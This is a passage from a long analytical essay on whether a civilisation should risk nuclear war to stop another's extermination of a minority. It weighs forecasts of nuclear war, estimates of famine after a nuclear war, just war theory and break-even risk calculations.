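| Experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill ten million by 2045 | 5% | About 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | About 0.05% |

Some of the differences are expected because a single bomb is more likely than a war that kills hundreds of millions. But experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in 2024 differed by a factor of five. Experts may know about dangers that generalists miss, or overrate the danger they have spent their careers studying. All the forecasts in the table predate February 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired.

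In a survey that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published in February 2025, about 40% of the strategists and other specialists who replied expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who thought a war more likely than not, but readers of headlines about such surveys can easily mistake it for a 40% chance of war.

Another method is to break the path to war into steps and multiply their probabilities. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and assumed that one in three such events would do so. He then guessed a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to nuclear use, and the same range for nuclear use becoming a full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of full-scale war by that one route. *Preliminary Automated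 Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 paper about feeding people after a catastrophe, cites two quantitative models that estimate the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year.

A needs to know how much its intervention would add to the risk, which yearly averages do not show. Williams and colleagues also asked how a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median participant thought it would triple. Tripling the median estimates would add ten percentage points to the experts' 5% and two to the superforecasters' 1%. This is probably the best available guide to a direct clash between equals, but it is rough. The forecasters may have imagined a Russian attack on a NATO country rather than a rescue. A world in which such a conflict breaks out is also likely to be more dangerous in other ways, so the conflict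 itself would probably not cause all of the increase.

A could make its own estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a general war. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that B strikes back at A's bases, a 50% chance that A then attacks B's nuclear forces or leadership, a 50% chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon after that, and a 40% chance that this becomes a general war. The product is 5%. If each probability is really 1.5 times as high, the product is about 25%. If A has overestimated each one by the same factor, it is about 1%. A's analysts could defend any of these figures, because each rests on reasonable guesses about the individual steps.

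The historical record cannot settle the matter either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war since then had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for the next 77 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, although the two figures differ by a factor of ten.

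Forecasters usually learn from their mistakes by making many predictions and seeing how they turn out, but nobody can do that with nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment mentions eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London within the next month. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. The workshop participants also disagreed profoundly about how escalation works. They differed even on the order of events, with some expecting a nuclear alert before the first hundred extra deaths and others after.

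Discarding the numerical estimates would be a mistake, because officials who refuse to state a probability still act on one. In 1961 American military chiefs gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success and described this to Kennedy as a "fair chance", which he apparently took to mean that the odds were good. A should ask its advisers for a range and ask which step they disagree about. It should be especially wary of a low figure from people who want the raid, or a high one from people who have already decided against it.

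### Famine after a nuclear war

In 2022, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimate of how a nuclear war would affect the food supply. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where no rain would wash it out and it would block sunlight for years. The team simulated the effects of several amounts of soot in a climate model, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war.

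| War | Weapons exploded | Soot | Direct deaths | People left without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller war | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger war | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

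In the largest war, farmland would cool by almost 15°C at worst, and the main crops would yield about 90% fewer calories three or four years later. The 5.3 billion people without food are about 80% of the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion. Far more people would starve than would die in the explosions, and many of those who starved would be in countries that took no part in the war.

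These totals depend on some strong assumptions. Countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. Half of the grain normally fed to animals goes to people. Each government gives as many people as possible the 1,911 calories a day they need, and everyone else gets nothing. This is more orderly than any real famine, so it lowers the estimated number of deaths. The team also left out lost fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light, all of which would raise the toll. On the other hand, it did not allow for people growing hardier crops or making food in new ways, or for the smaller population after the bombing. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes research on substitute foods that could cover part of the shortage, and argues that the long-term toll depends crucially on how food systems adapt. Trials under realistic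 conditions have barely begun, so it is too early to count on these foods.

The most important dispute is about how much soot the fires would make and how far it would spread. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what could end humanity, contrasts Xia's results with those of Jon Reisner's team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who expect less soot and less spread. Reisner's team simulated a fire in an American suburb, and their critics reply that a dense city has much more to burn. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) notes that most studies find the planet would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but differ on whether it would get there.

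Ross also observes that university scientists have tended to predict severe cooling, while those at American weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement. It may have, but university scientists who hope for disarmament also have a preferred answer, and neither motive is evidence of how high smoke will rise.

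The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed this research at Congress's request. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and gave no death toll. It concluded that the fires and the reactions of societies are especially poorly understood, and that errors accumulate from one step to the next, so nobody can calculate precise outcomes for a given war. It also considered plausible wars today far smaller than those in studies from the 1980s. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as Xia's, because the committee expects a country to fire about half its weapons and keep the rest in reserve. The committee's message at the launch was to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.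 A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

A general war would still be unacceptable. Even if Reisner is right about the soot, the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people. A and B have ten billion people between them, and the plausible death toll ranges from several hundred million to most of both civilisations. A should use that whole range rather than choose the end that suits a decision it has already made.

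### The risk of doing nothing

Staying out would not keep A safe. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and one in two, and he still ordered a blockade. The blockade raised the immediate risk, but as the National Academies observe, leaving the missiles in Cuba might have made nuclear war even more likely later.

B's killing of its minority could lead to war with A in several ways. Members of the minority may flee to A's territory, and B's forces may go after them, much as the Khmer Rouge raided Vietnam. A's government may refuse to act in the first year, only for its citizens to demand action in the fourth, after B has had more time to prepare. B's leaders may also conclude that their nuclear threat worked and try it again over something A cannot give up.

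The evidence is mixed for the last of these worries, which is popular with people who favour intervention. The political scientist Daryl Press studied crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War and found that leaders judged an opponent's threats mainly by its present strength and interests, not by whether it had backed down before. If he is right, A would lose less by staying out than it fears, because B would know that A cares more about its own cities than about B's minority, whatever A did about the camps.

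The effect on A's calculation can still be large. In the earlier example, the chance of general war over ten years was 3% if A stayed out and 8% if it intervened. If A decides that it has overlooked these dangers and that staying out really carries a 6% risk, the added risk of intervening falls from five percentage points to two. The added risk could fall further if a successful intervention would also end the dispute that might cause a later war. But A should also count the future wars that a rescue might cause, since a humiliated B might spend the next ten years preparing for revenge.

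### When the two sides are different species

The estimates so far come from humans dealing with humans. Baum and colleagues sorted possible contacts with another intelligent species into those that would help humanity, those that would make little difference and those that would harm it. The harmful ones include deliberate attacks and accidents, such as visitors spreading a disease or a computer virus. They gave no probabilities and warned that a long list of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely. They had a far more advanced species in mind, but some of their points also apply to species with comparable technology, and a few apply more strongly.

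Understanding each other's messages would be much harder. Baum and colleagues think early conversations might have to be about mathematics, because feelings and experiences would be so hard to convey. But A would most urgently need to tell B that it wants only to free the prisoners and does not mean to attack B itself. For B to believe this, the two species would need a shared idea of what a promise is and the consequences of breaking one. American and Soviet diplomats could misread each other badly even though they had studied each other's languages and history.

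A might also receive conflicting messages from different factions in B and not know which of them controlled the missiles. A change in B's leadership could change the whole relationship. Human states can often use spies and diplomats to work out who is in charge of another state. If B were a separate species, A might have no spies there, because none of its people could pass for one of B's.

Aliens who wanted to protect the rest of the galaxy from humanity would have reason to attack early, because an expanding civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. The same reasoning could tempt both A and B to strike first. If B is building its first colonies, A's generals may argue that they will never have a better chance to attack, and B's generals can guess this.

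Baum and colleagues offer some reasons for optimism, including that aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, so that the ones that last are mostly cooperative. This is reasonable for a species that has survived for a million years, but it offers little reassurance about B, which only recently acquired its most dangerous weapons and is already exterminating part of its own population.

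Living on separate planets would also remove some of the restraints that exist on Earth. Ross describes "self-assured destruction", the idea that even a successful nuclear attack could ruin the attacker by spoiling the climate for everyone. Soot from an attack on another planet would stay there. A government on Earth that releases a plague also has to worry that its own people will catch it, but a germ designed for one species might be harmless to another. For this reason, Baum and colleagues suggest that humans should be careful about revealing details of their biology.

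Distance could reduce the risk of war by giving A and B more time to respond to a warning. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves a president only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. With present technology, a spacecraft takes months to travel between Earth and Mars, while a radio message takes between about three and twenty-two minutes. If A and B were that far apart and could see each other's launches, they would have time to check a warning and ask for an explanation. They would lose most of that time if A stationed a rescue fleet in orbit around B's planet, because B could not tell whether the ships would collect refugees or fire warheads.

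## Weighing lives saved against the risk of war

A now has to compare its rough estimates of how many people an intervention would save and how much it would add to the risk of general war. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty made the same comparison in 2001 for intervention against the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It concluded that the consequences would probably rule out force against any of them, even in a case that met every other condition for intervention, and it thought the same was true of other major powers.

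### Major powers and double standards

The Commission reasoned that an intervention must not leave matters worse than inaction would. It held that a limited action to protect people is unjustified if it sets off a larger conflict, and accepted that some people "simply cannot be rescued except at unacceptable cost". It found it hard to imagine an attack on a major power that either avoided a major conflict or protected the victims, but gave no figures. This conclusion is a forecast, so it does not give major powers a right to be left alone. A could set the forecast aside for a particular operation if A had good evidence that the operation would work and that B would not retaliate.

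Critics can fairly say that outsiders who follow this advice will attack weak governments that murder their people and spare strong ones that do the same. The Commission replied that being unable to intervene in every deserving case is no reason to intervene in none. Gareth Evans, one of its two chairs, gave much the same answer about Libya in a 2011 article for Project Syndicate. He also warned that tolerance for double standards has limits, as Russia found when it used the Commission's doctrine to defend its 2008 invasion of Georgia.

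The reply is right about the people outsiders can rescue. Nobody in Chechnya would have been safer if NATO had also refused to help Kosovo's Albanians. *The issue of selectivity* (2011), a chapter in Ned Dobos's *Insurrection and Intervention*, separates two complaints that people often confuse. In the early 1990s the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, was angry that the world was helping Bosnians and neglecting Somalis, but he wanted more help for Somalis, not less for Bosnians. Other critics think selectivity makes the intervention itself wrong.

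The chapter considers three arguments for that harsher view. Selective enforcement might cancel the human rights treaties that an intervener claims to uphold, or it might be unfair to the state under attack. An intervention might also be wrong if it foreseeably causes the intervener to neglect a duty elsewhere, for instance because its army is busy. None of these arguments is convincing when the state left alone has nuclear weapons. Rulers who are murdering their own people cannot reasonably complain that more powerful rulers who do the same are left alone. And a government has no duty to start a war that would kill far more people than it saved, so it neglects no duty by staying out.

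Crossley (2020), in *Consistency, Protection, Responsibility*, makes the objection harder to dismiss. She defines consistency as treating similar cases alike, so different responses are a double standard only if the cases are similar enough. The prospect of nuclear war is plainly a relevant difference. The Broker's *The implications of the double standard within the concept of the R2P* likewise distinguishes a "structural" double standard, which comes from judging the prospects of success, from a "moral" one. But Crossley argues that caution about using force does not justify giving some victims less protection overall, because governments can also use diplomacy, sanctions and relief. She cites the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer, who noted that police cannot enforce every law, yet nobody concludes that they may enforce only the ones they feel like enforcing. A is therefore still obliged to help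 the minority in safer ways, even though fear of war may excuse it from bombing the camps. The Commission also thought sanctions and other pressure should remain available against major powers.

The Commission did not consider how governments might respond to its advice. If having enough weapons deters intervention, a government planning an atrocity has a reason to acquire them. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and NATO attacked it in 2011. North Korea's foreign ministry responded that the disarmament deal had been a way of preparing Libya for invasion. North Korea had wanted nuclear weapons long before the attack, but the attack can hardly have encouraged it to disarm.

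### The break-even risk

A simple calculation shows how much added risk of war an intervention can justify. Let *S* be the number of people who will die without an intervention and whom a successful one would save, and let *q* be its chance of success. *C* is the number of deaths in the limited war, and *D* the number in a general war. On average the intervention itself saves *qS* − *C* lives. If it adds *p* to the risk of general war, it also costs *pD* lives on average. It saves lives on balance only if

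*p* < (*qS* − *C*) / *D*

An intervention to stop an atrocity about the size of the Rwandan genocide might have an even chance of saving 800,000 people, and the limited war might kill 100,000. It would then save a net 300,000 lives on average. If a general war would kill five billion people, the intervention must add less than 0.006%, or about one in 17,000, to the risk of such a war to save more lives than it costs on average. If a general war would kill 100 million, the limit is 0.3%. If the chance of success is below 12.5%, the limited war alone would kill more people than the intervention saved on average, so no added risk would be acceptable.

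The table keeps the same chance of success and the same deaths in the limited war, and changes the number of victims.

| People to save | Lives saved on average | Highest acceptable added risk if a general war kills five billion | Highest acceptable added risk if it kills 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 300,000 | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| 6 million | 2.9 million | 0.06% | 2.9% |
| 30 million | 14.9 million | 0.3% | 14.9% |
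| 100 million | 49.9 million | 1% | 49.9% |

The forecasts described earlier suggest that a direct conflict between Russia and NATO would add two to ten percentage points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed five billion people, even two points would mean 100 million expected deaths, and no intervention in the table would be worth it. If it killed 100 million, two points would mean two million expected deaths and ten points would mean ten million. An intervention with an even chance of success would then be worth it only if it could save at least 4.2 million people at the lower risk, or about 20 million at the higher one. The Commission's conclusion is therefore probably right for nearly all atrocities, but there are conceivable exceptions, such as a war to save six million people at the lower risk and the lower death toll.

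A's plan to raid the camps adds far too much risk of war. On its earlier assumptions, the raids would save 2.2 million people on average, before subtracting deaths in the fighting. If a general war killed five billion, A could accept an added risk of 0.04 percentage points, but it expects the raids to add five, more than a hundred times as much. Better bombers would not solve the problem, because even if A could instantly save all 24 million people it expects to die, without losing anyone, it could accept an added risk of only about half a percentage point. A would have to find a plan much less likely to lead to war, even if that plan saved fewer people.

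### Whose deaths count, and for how much

So far the calculation counts only deaths, and it counts them all equally. Many people would reject one or both of those assumptions.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Suppose a general war has a 1% chance of ending in extinction, and a trillion people would otherwise live in the future. That adds ten billion lost lives, on average, to the five billion deaths. For the atrocity with 800,000 victims, the acceptable risk falls from 0.006% to 0.002%. If A expects a quadrillion future people, it falls to 0.000003%.

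With figures like these, the victims barely affect the calculation, and A's decision depends on which choice makes extinction less likely. That choice may not be staying out, because B could also cause a catastrophe later if it keeps making nuclear threats. People who think nobody loses anything by never being born will give extinction much less weight beyond the deaths themselves. Even if A rejects that view, it should be wary of letting a guess about the distant future decide whether it helps people who are dying now. But it would be strange to treat the end of both civilisations as no worse than the total of the individual deaths.

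The deaths of people who take part in the atrocity might count for less. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan (2024) holds that harm to people who are morally liable to it does not count in judging whether a war is proportionate. If every Russian soldier in Ukraine is liable to be killed, no number of Russian military deaths can make Ukraine's defence disproportionate. If 60,000 of the 100,000 people killed in a limited war were camp guards and the soldiers protecting them, leaving them out would raise the acceptable risk in the smallest case only from 0.006% to 0.0072%.

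A general war would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the camps. McMahan thinks many Russian civilians bear enough responsibility for their government's war to be liable to the small hardships of sanctions, but not enough to be liable to be killed. If half the dead were A's own people, giving no weight to deaths in B would only double the acceptable risk.

A could also discount the deaths on the grounds that B, which would launch the missiles, is responsible for them and A is not. McMahan notes that some just war theorists are unwilling to accept that an aggressor can make a just defence disproportionate merely by threatening something terrible enough. He thinks it can, and he seems to be right. If a kidnapper will blow up a school when the police storm his house, he is the children's murderer, but a police chief who knows this still should not storm the house to free one hostage.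 B's responsibility might justify some discount, but the camp raids would be proportionate only if A counted each death in a general war as less than a hundredth of a death in the camps.

Wars can also protect things other than lives. Durham University's *Ukraine must not capitulate to a forced deal with Russia* (2025) argues that a just war aims to defeat the power to inflict death at will, not to reduce the number of probable deaths. Its examples are the Haitian revolution and the American Civil War. The Civil War killed about 700,000 soldiers and ended the enslavement of nearly four million people. It looks like a disaster if only deaths count, but worthwhile if freeing one person from slavery counts for more than about a sixth of a life. Counting only deaths will also always favour surrender in what philosophers call a bloodless invasion, where the invader will kill only those who resist.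 *Against the Odds* discusses such invasions in relation to Ukraine.

This is a good objection to using the calculation for slavery or conquest. It matters less for B's camps, where A would mainly be saving lives. If A counted each rescued prisoner three times to allow for freedom and justice, the raids would still fall short by a factor of nearly forty. Survivors of a general war might not have much freedom either.

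A would also have to repeat the calculation once the fighting began. Just war theorists generally agree that a war can become unjust if it does too much harm, which the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf calls exceeding a "proportionality budget". For A, the danger of general war could grow much faster than the number of dead. If B moved its missiles to hidden launch sites in the second week, the added risk might rise from five points to twenty when only a few thousand people had died. A might then have to stop fighting even if its generals thought it was winning.

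### Nuclear threats as a shield for atrocity

McMahan applies his view to whether NATO should fight for Ukraine. He calls Ukraine's defence a paradigm of a just war, but thinks direct intervention by NATO would clearly be disproportionate because of the danger of escalation. His argument depends on the likelihood that Putin would use nuclear weapons against NATO forces if they intervened, and that NATO might then reply in kind. He does not object to arming Ukraine. By the time he wrote, sending it more of the same kinds of weapons seemed to carry little risk of provoking a nuclear attack.

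The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 2022 that the danger to Ukraine and the world required concessions to Russia. McMahan answered that Ukrainians have the right to decide what dangers they will face to avoid subjugation, but he agreed that the danger to everyone else could make even Ukraine's own defence disproportionate. Similarly, B's minority could consent to the risk from A's bombs, but not to a nuclear war on behalf of ten billion other people.

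McMahan recognises an uncomfortable consequence of his view. He says that one of the two most important uses of nuclear weapons is to stop outsiders from helping the victims of conventional attacks, and that this usually works without an explicit threat. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) calls Russia's conduct an unjust use of deterrence, because Russia threatens nuclear attack to make its aggression easier and not as a last defence against other people's weapons. McMahan adds that Russia might get the same result without nuclear weapons, by threatening to starve countries that depend on grain shipments. *All Options Are on the Table* (Hood and Cormier, 2026) argues that the law urgently needs strengthening if it is to protect anyone against nuclear threats. Even a clear ban would probably not restrain B's government, which is already committing a much worse crime.

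In *What We Owe to Ukrainians*, an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the philosopher Sophia Anastazievsky (2024) argues that other countries have a duty to intervene on Ukraine's side unless something outweighs it. She bases this duty partly on Ukrainians' claim to rescue and partly on the security assurances that the United States and Britain gave Ukraine in 1994, when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. She also argues that countries that send arms and promise to help for "as long as it takes" have led Ukrainians to rely on them, and she compares insufficient aid to putting people in a leaky lifeboat. She thinks the nuclear danger could outweigh the duty, but she doubts that giving in to nuclear threats is even the safer course.

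Anastazievsky objects that people often look only at the danger of intervening. If Russia wins by making nuclear threats, it may threaten other neighbours, including NATO members whose allies have promised to defend them. Other governments may copy it, and she reports that Chinese military analysts have already noticed how well the threats seem to have worked. Countries without nuclear weapons may decide they need them. Intervening could then add little risk, or even reduce it. She does not claim to have shown that it would, and she accepts that any use of nuclear weapons would make later use more likely. She wants governments to estimate the risks of intervening and of not intervening before they decide.

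That is the right comparison. In the earlier example, the chance of general war over ten years was 3% if A stayed out and 8% if it intervened. Suppose that staying out also encourages three more nuclear threats in later decades, each with a 2% chance of causing a general war. The total risk of staying out then rises to about 8.7%. Intervening is slightly safer than that only if it prevents all three threats. If it prevents only two, its total risk is 9.8%.

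There is some reason to doubt that it would. If Press is right about past crises, staying out would encourage new threats less than Anastazievsky fears. An intervention might also lead other governments to build larger arsenals, or to put them on a hair trigger so that outsiders believe their threats.

Anastazievsky's argument is stronger for Ukraine than for B. Russia is taking land from a neighbour, and a government that gains territory by making threats may want more. B's government is using threats to protect what it does at home, and once it has killed the whole minority it may demand nothing more of A. The worse danger in B's case is that other heavily armed governments will conclude that they can exterminate people safely. Millions of people could die as a result, even if a general war became no more likely, so A should count their lives among those an intervention might save.

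### Deterrence that has already failed

Because A cannot guard the camps or occupy B, its raids would have to work mainly by convincing B's rulers that their losses from continuing the extermination would be too great. Fabre's *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts* (2024) examines whether an outsider may use force in this way. It covers wars between states, not conflicts within one, but Fabre notes that her worries about a clash between great powers probably apply to any such clash, whatever its justification.

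In Fabre's main case, one state attacks another and an outsider uses limited force to show that it will use more if the attacks continue. This can deter the attacker only if it believes the threat and would rather stop than suffer it. Fabre thinks such force can be justified in principle. She is stricter about extra force meant to frighten other governments, because it may use one state's people as a mere means of protecting someone else. She accepts it only if the attacker's own wrongdoing is suitably connected to what those governments might do, for instance by foreseeably encouraging them. On this view, A could not bomb B harder simply to make an example of it.

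The outsider starts at a disadvantage because its earlier threats have failed. To be believed this time, it may have to use more force, which can trap it in an escalating war. If it holds back, the crisis may get worse anyway. Fabre thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it, other things being equal, so the outsider should hold back, especially if escalation would do more harm than staying out. She admits the awkward result that deterrent force works best against weak states, which least need deterring, and worst against those that can do the most damage.

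Her example involving two nuclear powers is a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the United States used conventional force against China to deter an invasion, China would ask what greater force was supposed to follow. A nuclear threat would be hard to believe, because China could reply in kind. A conventional threat might work, but only if China, believing that the United States had ruled out nuclear weapons, still chose not to hit back with its own large conventional forces. Fabre calls this "a hugely risky gamble", and A would be making a similar one.

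Fabre also considers what leaders should do when they cannot tell whether a local war will become a global crisis. They may start an unnecessary war or fail to prevent a disaster. When the two risks are about equal, she would prefer not to do harm. Governments can exaggerate or deny a crisis depending on whether they want a war. She suggests a separate international body to judge whether force is warranted, with members from governments, UN agencies and human rights groups. The Security Council would still have to authorise any war, and governments would answer afterwards for wrongly refusing to act as well as for wrongly attacking. She is pessimistic that powerful states would agree. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine.

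Fabre concludes that deterrent force is justified in some cases, but doubts that it is against nuclear powers. She thinks people should take seriously the possibility that avoiding direct military force is the right response to the gravest threats to peace.

Fabre's argument about failed deterrence applies fully to A, because B's rulers have already threatened war and have gone on killing while A watched. Her argument about uncertainty applies less well. The leaders she describes may be wrong about whether the harm they fear will happen at all, whereas A knows that the killing is under way and is uncertain only about the war. A can also reject the raids without believing that causing harm is worse than allowing it, because on most plausible estimates the raids would lead to more deaths.

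### Mistakes in using the calculation

A figure such as 0.006% is less precise than it looks, because it comes from guesses. Lowering the assumed death toll of a general war from five billion to 100 million makes the figure fifty times larger. A's estimate of the added risk is no more certain, since modest changes to each step moved it from 1% to 25%. A should therefore compare ranges. If a general war would kill between 300 million and nine billion people, the highest risk A could accept for the camp raids is between about 0.02% and 0.7%. Even the lowest estimate of the added risk is above that range, so the raids fail on all these figures unless staying out carries a risk of war that A has overlooked. If the ranges overlapped, the calculation would not settle the matter, and A's officials should say so.

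The calculation is almost useless for small actions. If a general war would kill five billion people, A could accept an added risk of war of up to one in 125,000 to save about 40,000 people by smuggling. No analyst can say whether the smuggling would add more or less risk than that. The same is true of even a letter of protest, so a government that insisted on knowing would never act. A government would do better to look at how B has reacted to similar actions before.

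People also go wrong by treating the worst outcome as certain. Catholic World Report's *Just war theory and the Russo-Ukrainian war* (2022) argued against a no-fly zone over Ukraine on the grounds that officials who take any action that risks nuclear war would be as guilty as Putin of breaking the moral rules of war. A no-fly zone was dangerous, but taken literally, this principle would also condemn Kennedy's blockade of Cuba and perhaps a decision to leave the missiles there, since both carried some risk. When The Irish Times asked Murphy, a just war scholar, whether even the smallest added risk of nuclear war should rule out intervention, he said he would not go quite that far.

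Anastazievsky describes the usual form of this mistake, in which people assume that Russia will carry out its threat and that any use of nuclear weapons will then lead to total war. If A treated each of the four steps in its calculation as certain, its estimate of the risk would rise from 5% to 100%. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Nuclear Talk Versus Nuclear Walk* advises NATO to treat Russia's nuclear threats as empty and support Ukraine more firmly. The threats may be mostly bluff, but if a general war would kill five billion people, even a 1% chance that they are serious would matter a great deal.

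Finally, a government that judges each case separately may overlook how its decisions affect what others expect it to do. Pruss (2024), in *Proportionality and deterrence*, imagines a country with a warlike but fairly mild neighbour. Resisting an invasion would do more harm than good, but the neighbour will probably never invade if it knows that the country will resist. Having a policy of resistance therefore does good, even though carrying it out after an invasion would be wrong. Pruss doubts that pretending to have such a policy is a solution, partly because it may involve lying and partly because a fierce, patriotic army might ignore a secret order to surrender. He is torn between giving up such policies altogether and giving some weight to standing by them.

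A might have announced years ago that it would bomb the camps of any government that began an extermination. Suppose that without this threat there was a 10% chance that B would start one and kill 24 million people, which is 2.4 million deaths on average. Carrying out the threat would cause about 270 million deaths on average, nearly all from the added risk of general war. The policy would therefore save lives only if it cut the chance of an extermination from 10% to below 0.9%, which means deterring more than nine out of ten governments that would otherwise have gone ahead. Those governments could do the same calculation and conclude that A was bluffing.

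## Deciding how much to risk for outsiders

A's raids on the camps would probably kill more people than they saved, but a smaller operation might not. Suppose A could smuggle out 50,000 of the minority, about 40,000 of whom would otherwise have died, but would lose 500 of its own agents. Suppose it also knew, as no real government could, that the smuggling would add one in 500,000 to the risk of a general war that would kill five billion people, half of them its own. That added risk amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, so the operation would save about 40,000 people and kill 10,500 on average, including the agents. But 5,500 of those deaths would be among A's own people, for the sake of strangers. A's people might reasonably ask whether they have to accept this, and whether their government may accept it for them.

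### Grotius and Vattel

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made an influential case for intervention in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), in the chapter *The Causes of Undertaking War for Others*. He allowed foreigners to fight for people whose rulers treat them with extreme cruelty, because such rulers lose the rights of independent sovereigns. He accepted that subjects might have no right to take up arms themselves, since they owe their ruler allegiance, but foreigners owe that ruler none. He compared the foreign power to a guardian, who can bring a lawsuit that a ward cannot. Criddle's *Three Grotian Theories of Humanitarian Intervention* calls interveners of this kind temporary legal guardians. Grotius knew that ambitious rulers would abuse the permission, but he argued that abuse does not remove the right, just as swords are still instruments of defence even though robbers use them.

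He did not turn the permission into a duty. He wrote that nobody has to help others at evident danger to himself, and that a state may put its own preservation first. Fasan's rule against suicide would later allow the same. He held that even a ruler whose own subject has a just grievance against foreigners need not go to war over it if the war would harm most of the other subjects. If A's government may leave one of its own citizens without redress to spare the rest, it can hardly owe more to B's minority.

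In Book II of *The Law of Nations*, Vattel held that a state owes other states whatever it owes itself, as long as they really need the help and it can provide it without neglecting its own people. He thought a state must defend a neighbour against unjust attack by a powerful enemy if it can do so "without exposing [itself] to great danger".

He considered the objection that a ruler should not sacrifice soldiers' lives for a foreign nation that is not an ally. He answered that the ruler's own nation may need rescuing one day, so it gains from keeping up the habit of mutual aid. He gave the example of King John Sobieski of Poland, who relieved Vienna from a Turkish siege in 1683 and may have saved his own kingdom by doing so. This is a good argument on a crowded continent, but it gives A very little reason to act, because no other civilisation is close enough to rescue A in return.

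Vattel also held that a nation may ask for help but not demand it, and that the nation it asks may judge for itself whether helping is too dangerous. If that nation refuses unreasonably, it behaves badly, but nobody may force it to help. A nervous government could use this rule to justify refusing almost any request.

Glanville, in *Is Just Intervention Morally Obligatory?*, traces the limit on how much people must sacrifice for strangers to Cicero. Cicero said that a man who fails to defend others when he can is as much at fault as if he had abandoned his parents or his country, but he limited what people owe to strangers to help they can give without loss to themselves. Tesón writes of an obligation to rescue victims of tyranny "at a reasonable cost", but none of these writers says what cost is reasonable.

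### How much one's own people may count

Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* sets a very high limit on how much people must sacrifice to help others. Singer argued that people who can prevent something bad must do so unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. In his example, a man who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning has to wade in, even though he will ruin his clothes. Singer thought it made no difference whether the child was ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could help too.

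Singer wrote the essay in November 1971 about the refugees from East Pakistan, weeks before India went to war there. He was asking for relief money, but his principle also applies to risking lives. Deaths in A and deaths in the camps matter equally, so A would have to accept 5,500 deaths to prevent many more. It would not have to carry out the raids, which sacrifice more lives than they save. Singer also offered a weaker principle, under which people may refuse to help if it would mean giving up anything morally significant. An agent's life is morally significant, so under this principle A would only have to give things like money and shelter.

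Steinhoff (2016), in *Is There a Duty to Militarily Intervene to Stop a Genocide?*, denies that anyone has a duty to save strangers at considerable sacrifice, even a duty that other considerations could outweigh. He argues that a man who breaks a promise for a good reason may still owe compensation to the person he let down, but if he lets a stranger die because he would have lost an arm in the rescue, he owes the stranger's family nothing. This test seems to rule out too many duties. People who ignore a famine appeal that would have cost them the price of a coffee don't owe compensation either, and many of them would admit that they should have given.

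In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a position between these two. He thought people naturally care about their own lives and projects far more than an impartial observer would, and that morality should make room for this. He would therefore let them multiply their own losses by some number before comparing them with what others would gain. If the multiplied loss is larger, they may refuse to help, though they are also free to make the sacrifice.

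On average, the smuggling would save 35,000 people outside A, after subtracting 5,000 deaths outside A from the added risk of war. If A gives each of its own people five times the weight of an outsider, its loss of 5,500 counts as 27,500, which is less than 35,000, so it still has to go ahead. If it gives them ten times the weight, the loss counts as 55,000 and it may refuse. The table shows the highest added risk at which A would have to smuggle people out.

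| Weight A gives its own people's lives | Highest added risk at which A must act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 127,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 192,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 786,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 8.5 million |
| More than 80 | None, because the loss of the agents is enough to justify refusing |

If the risk is above the limit for A's chosen weight but below 1 in 127,000, A may act or refuse. If it is above 1 in 127,000, the smuggling is expected to lead to more deaths than it prevents, and A should not do it.

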